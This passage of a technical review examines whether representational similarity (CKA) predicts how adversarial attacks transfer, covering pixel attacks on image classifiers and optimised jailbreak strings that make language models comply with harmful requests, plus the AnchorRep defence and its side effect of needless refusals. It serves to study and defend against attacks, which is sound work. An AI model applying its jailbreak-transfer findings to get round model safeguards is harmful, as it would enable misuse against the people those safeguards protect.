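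A hidden unit with one main role can also respond weakly to other things, and adversarial attacks work by adding up many weak effects. Dong and colleagues had found that units with a clear role on real photographs often responded to unrelated objects in attacked ones. The 2026 findings therefore make it less likely that the hidden units themselves mix many concepts, but they do not rule out interference in the narrower representations between them.

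The rotation argument depends partly on whether units have recognisable functions. If they do, a layer's axes are not arbitrary, and two similar networks may differ mainly in the order and scale of their units. An attacker could then pair units that have the same function and rearrange an activation vector to match the victim network. Cammarata's estimate comes from a language model, so it is uncertain how well this would work in an image classifier.

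### Whether CKA predicts transfer between image classifiers

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) might predict how well pixel attacks transfer, since rotation affects neither CKA nor that transfer. Klause and Bunzel (2025) tested this on 20 convolutional networks and 14 attacks in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*. Their CKA scores, averaged over the layers of each pair of networks, ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, which left little variation to compare with transfer.

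Four measures of correlation showed no consistent relationship between CKA and transfer. The two seemed related for AlexNet and for the VGG and DenseNet networks, but not for ResNet or RegNet, and the relationship did not hold across all the networks for any attack. Some of the highest correlations came from attacks made on AlexNet, but those attacks' success rates differed by only seven percentage points across the other networks.

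Klause and Bunzel had more success with a decision tree, a model that makes predictions through a series of yes-or-no splits. It predicted transfer almost perfectly for attacks that don't use the network's gradients and for Carlini and Wagner's attacks. But these attacks transferred at almost the same rate everywhere, about 92% to 94% with a standard deviation of three points, so always predicting the average would also give a mean squared error close to zero, about 0.0009.

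The tree's inputs also included the number of layers in each network. That number often identifies the network, and the same networks appeared in both the training and test data, so the tree could have learned how vulnerable each network is without using CKA.

The success rates are hard to believe. On average, attacks succeeded 87% of the time on the network they were made for, but most succeeded 89% to 94% of the time on other networks. Projected gradient descent transferred more often when it aimed for a chosen class (75%) than when any wrong class counted as success (46%), although aiming for a chosen class should be harder.

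Even so, Cox and Bunzel (2025) rely on this study in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* to recommend how companies should test their models. To cover a wider range of possible attacks, they propose using attacks built on at least one surrogate whose CKA with the tested model is above about 0.55 and one whose CKA is below about 0.35, but they report no new transfer experiments. The thresholds are near the ends of the range Klause and Bunzel found, so suitable surrogates may be scarce.

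Cox and Bunzel also summarise Demontis and co-workers' explanation of transfer, which suggests why CKA predicts transfer poorly. Transfer depends on how strongly the victim's loss responds to small input changes, how well the two models' gradients agree and how variable the surrogate's loss is. CKA on ordinary photographs measures none of these, because it only compares where the two networks place the images. An attack depends on how the representations move when the pixels change.

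### AnchorRep: lowering CKA on purpose

In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) found a stronger relationship between CKA and transfer in language models, but only among related models. They optimised short strings of text on each model to make it comply with harmful requests, then added the same strings to requests to other models. Within model families, the strings tended to transfer better between pairs with higher CKA, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Between families, the correlation was −0.34, so the strings tended to transfer slightly less well between more similar models.

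The correlation of 0.91 excludes one model, Hermes-2, because attacks transferred to it from related models succeeded much less often than attacks transferred from it to them. With Hermes-2 included, the correlation was 0.78.

The correlation also partly reflects differences between model families. Of the 26 pairs, 15 came from the Mistral family, whose members have a CKA of about 1.00 with each other. Attacks transferred more in every one of these pairs than in any pair from the other two families. If the Mistral pairs also had the highest CKA scores, as the reported ranges suggest, the difference between families alone would produce a correlation of about 0.73. The Mistral models may refuse less reliably. Between 60% and 82% of the attacks from each source succeeded against NeuralChat, a member of that family, while no more than 1% succeeded against Llama-3, however similar the source was.

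Wertheizer and colleagues then changed CKA directly, which in principle tests whether CKA causes transfer. Their defence, AnchorRep, trains a small add-on to the model. One term in the training objective lowers the CKA between the model's middle-layer representations of harmful requests and those of another model, the anchor. Other terms steer the model towards refusing harmful requests and keep its answers to harmless ones close to its original answers. The training uses 30 harmful requests and no attacks.

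With the defence, the share of successful attacks on Mistral-7B fell from 36% to 1.1%. It also fell on four other models, but fewer than 3% of attacks on each had succeeded before the defence, so nearly all the evidence that the defence works comes from Mistral-7B.

Wertheizer and colleagues also retrained Mistral-7B with different weights on the CKA part and left the rest of the objective unchanged. The last column shows the change in how often the model refused harmless requests that sound harmful:

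| Weight on CKA | CKA on harmful requests | Successful transferred attacks | Change in needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.576 | 0.0% | +32.4 points |
| 0.18 | 0.541 | 0.0% | +76.4 points |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 0.277 | 1.1% | +4.1 points |
| 1.4 | 0.198 | 0.5% | +49.0 points |

Transfer disappeared even when the training did not use CKA, and CKA on harmful requests stayed at 0.576. Lowering CKA was therefore not necessary to stop transfer. At the chosen weight, the CKA term seems to have kept the model from refusing too much, but that does not make CKA the cause of transfer.

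When Wertheizer and colleagues trained with the CKA part alone, successful attacks also became rare, but making that part strong enough for full protection worsened the model's answers to harmless requests. This damage could itself make the model hard to misuse, regardless of how similar it is to other models.

Two other results suggest that the defence makes the model generally harder to attack. The success rate of attacks made directly on Mistral-7B, which involve no transfer, fell from 77% to 2%. Circuit Breakers and RepBend, two earlier defences that do not target CKA, reduced transfer to Mistral-7B to 1.0% and 1.9%, though both made some of the model's answers to harmless requests unintelligible.

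A better test would be to lower a model's CKA with one source and check whether attacks from that source weaken more than attacks from others. Wertheizer and colleagues' results can't settle this because almost every attack failed. The number of successful attacks from the anchor fell from 47 in 100 to 1, and attacks from each of the other sources succeeded at most three times.

It is also uncertain how much the CKA part could have affected training at each step. Wertheizer and colleagues give the number of requests per calculation as 8 to 16 in one place and 2 to 4 in another. With exactly two requests, centring places the two representations at equal distances on opposite sides of zero in any network. Any two networks then appear to arrange them identically, so CKA is always 1 and would provide no gradient at those steps.

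### Where CKA and transfer come apart

CKA cannot show that an activation vector will transfer between networks, because rotating a network's representations changes the vector's effect but not the CKA. If the representations of two wide networks differ only by a random rotation, their CKA is exactly 1, but a vector taken from one loses nearly all its effect in the other.

Gupta and colleagues' results for language models also show that a high CKA does not guarantee transfer. They measured both CKA and the average cosine between two models' activations for the same text, which, unlike CKA, changes under rotation. Among the 13 relatives, CKA was above 0.99, the average cosine was above 0.9, and the inserted vectors transferred. Among independently developed models, CKA ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99, but the average cosine was always below 0.05 and the vectors mostly failed to transfer.

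Conversely, pixel attacks can transfer between networks whose representations have low measured similarity. They transfer perfectly between the rescaled networks in *Contravariance Theory* if the readouts undo the scaling, even though the networks' CKA is only 0.02.

The average cosine separated Gupta and colleagues' two groups of language models, but a high average doesn't guarantee transfer. A large component that all texts share can raise it without making the later layers respond alike. Inserted vectors also transferred between the vision-language models, even though the models' representations just after the projector were dissimilar. The surest way to find out whether a vector transfers is to add it to the second model and measure the change in the output.
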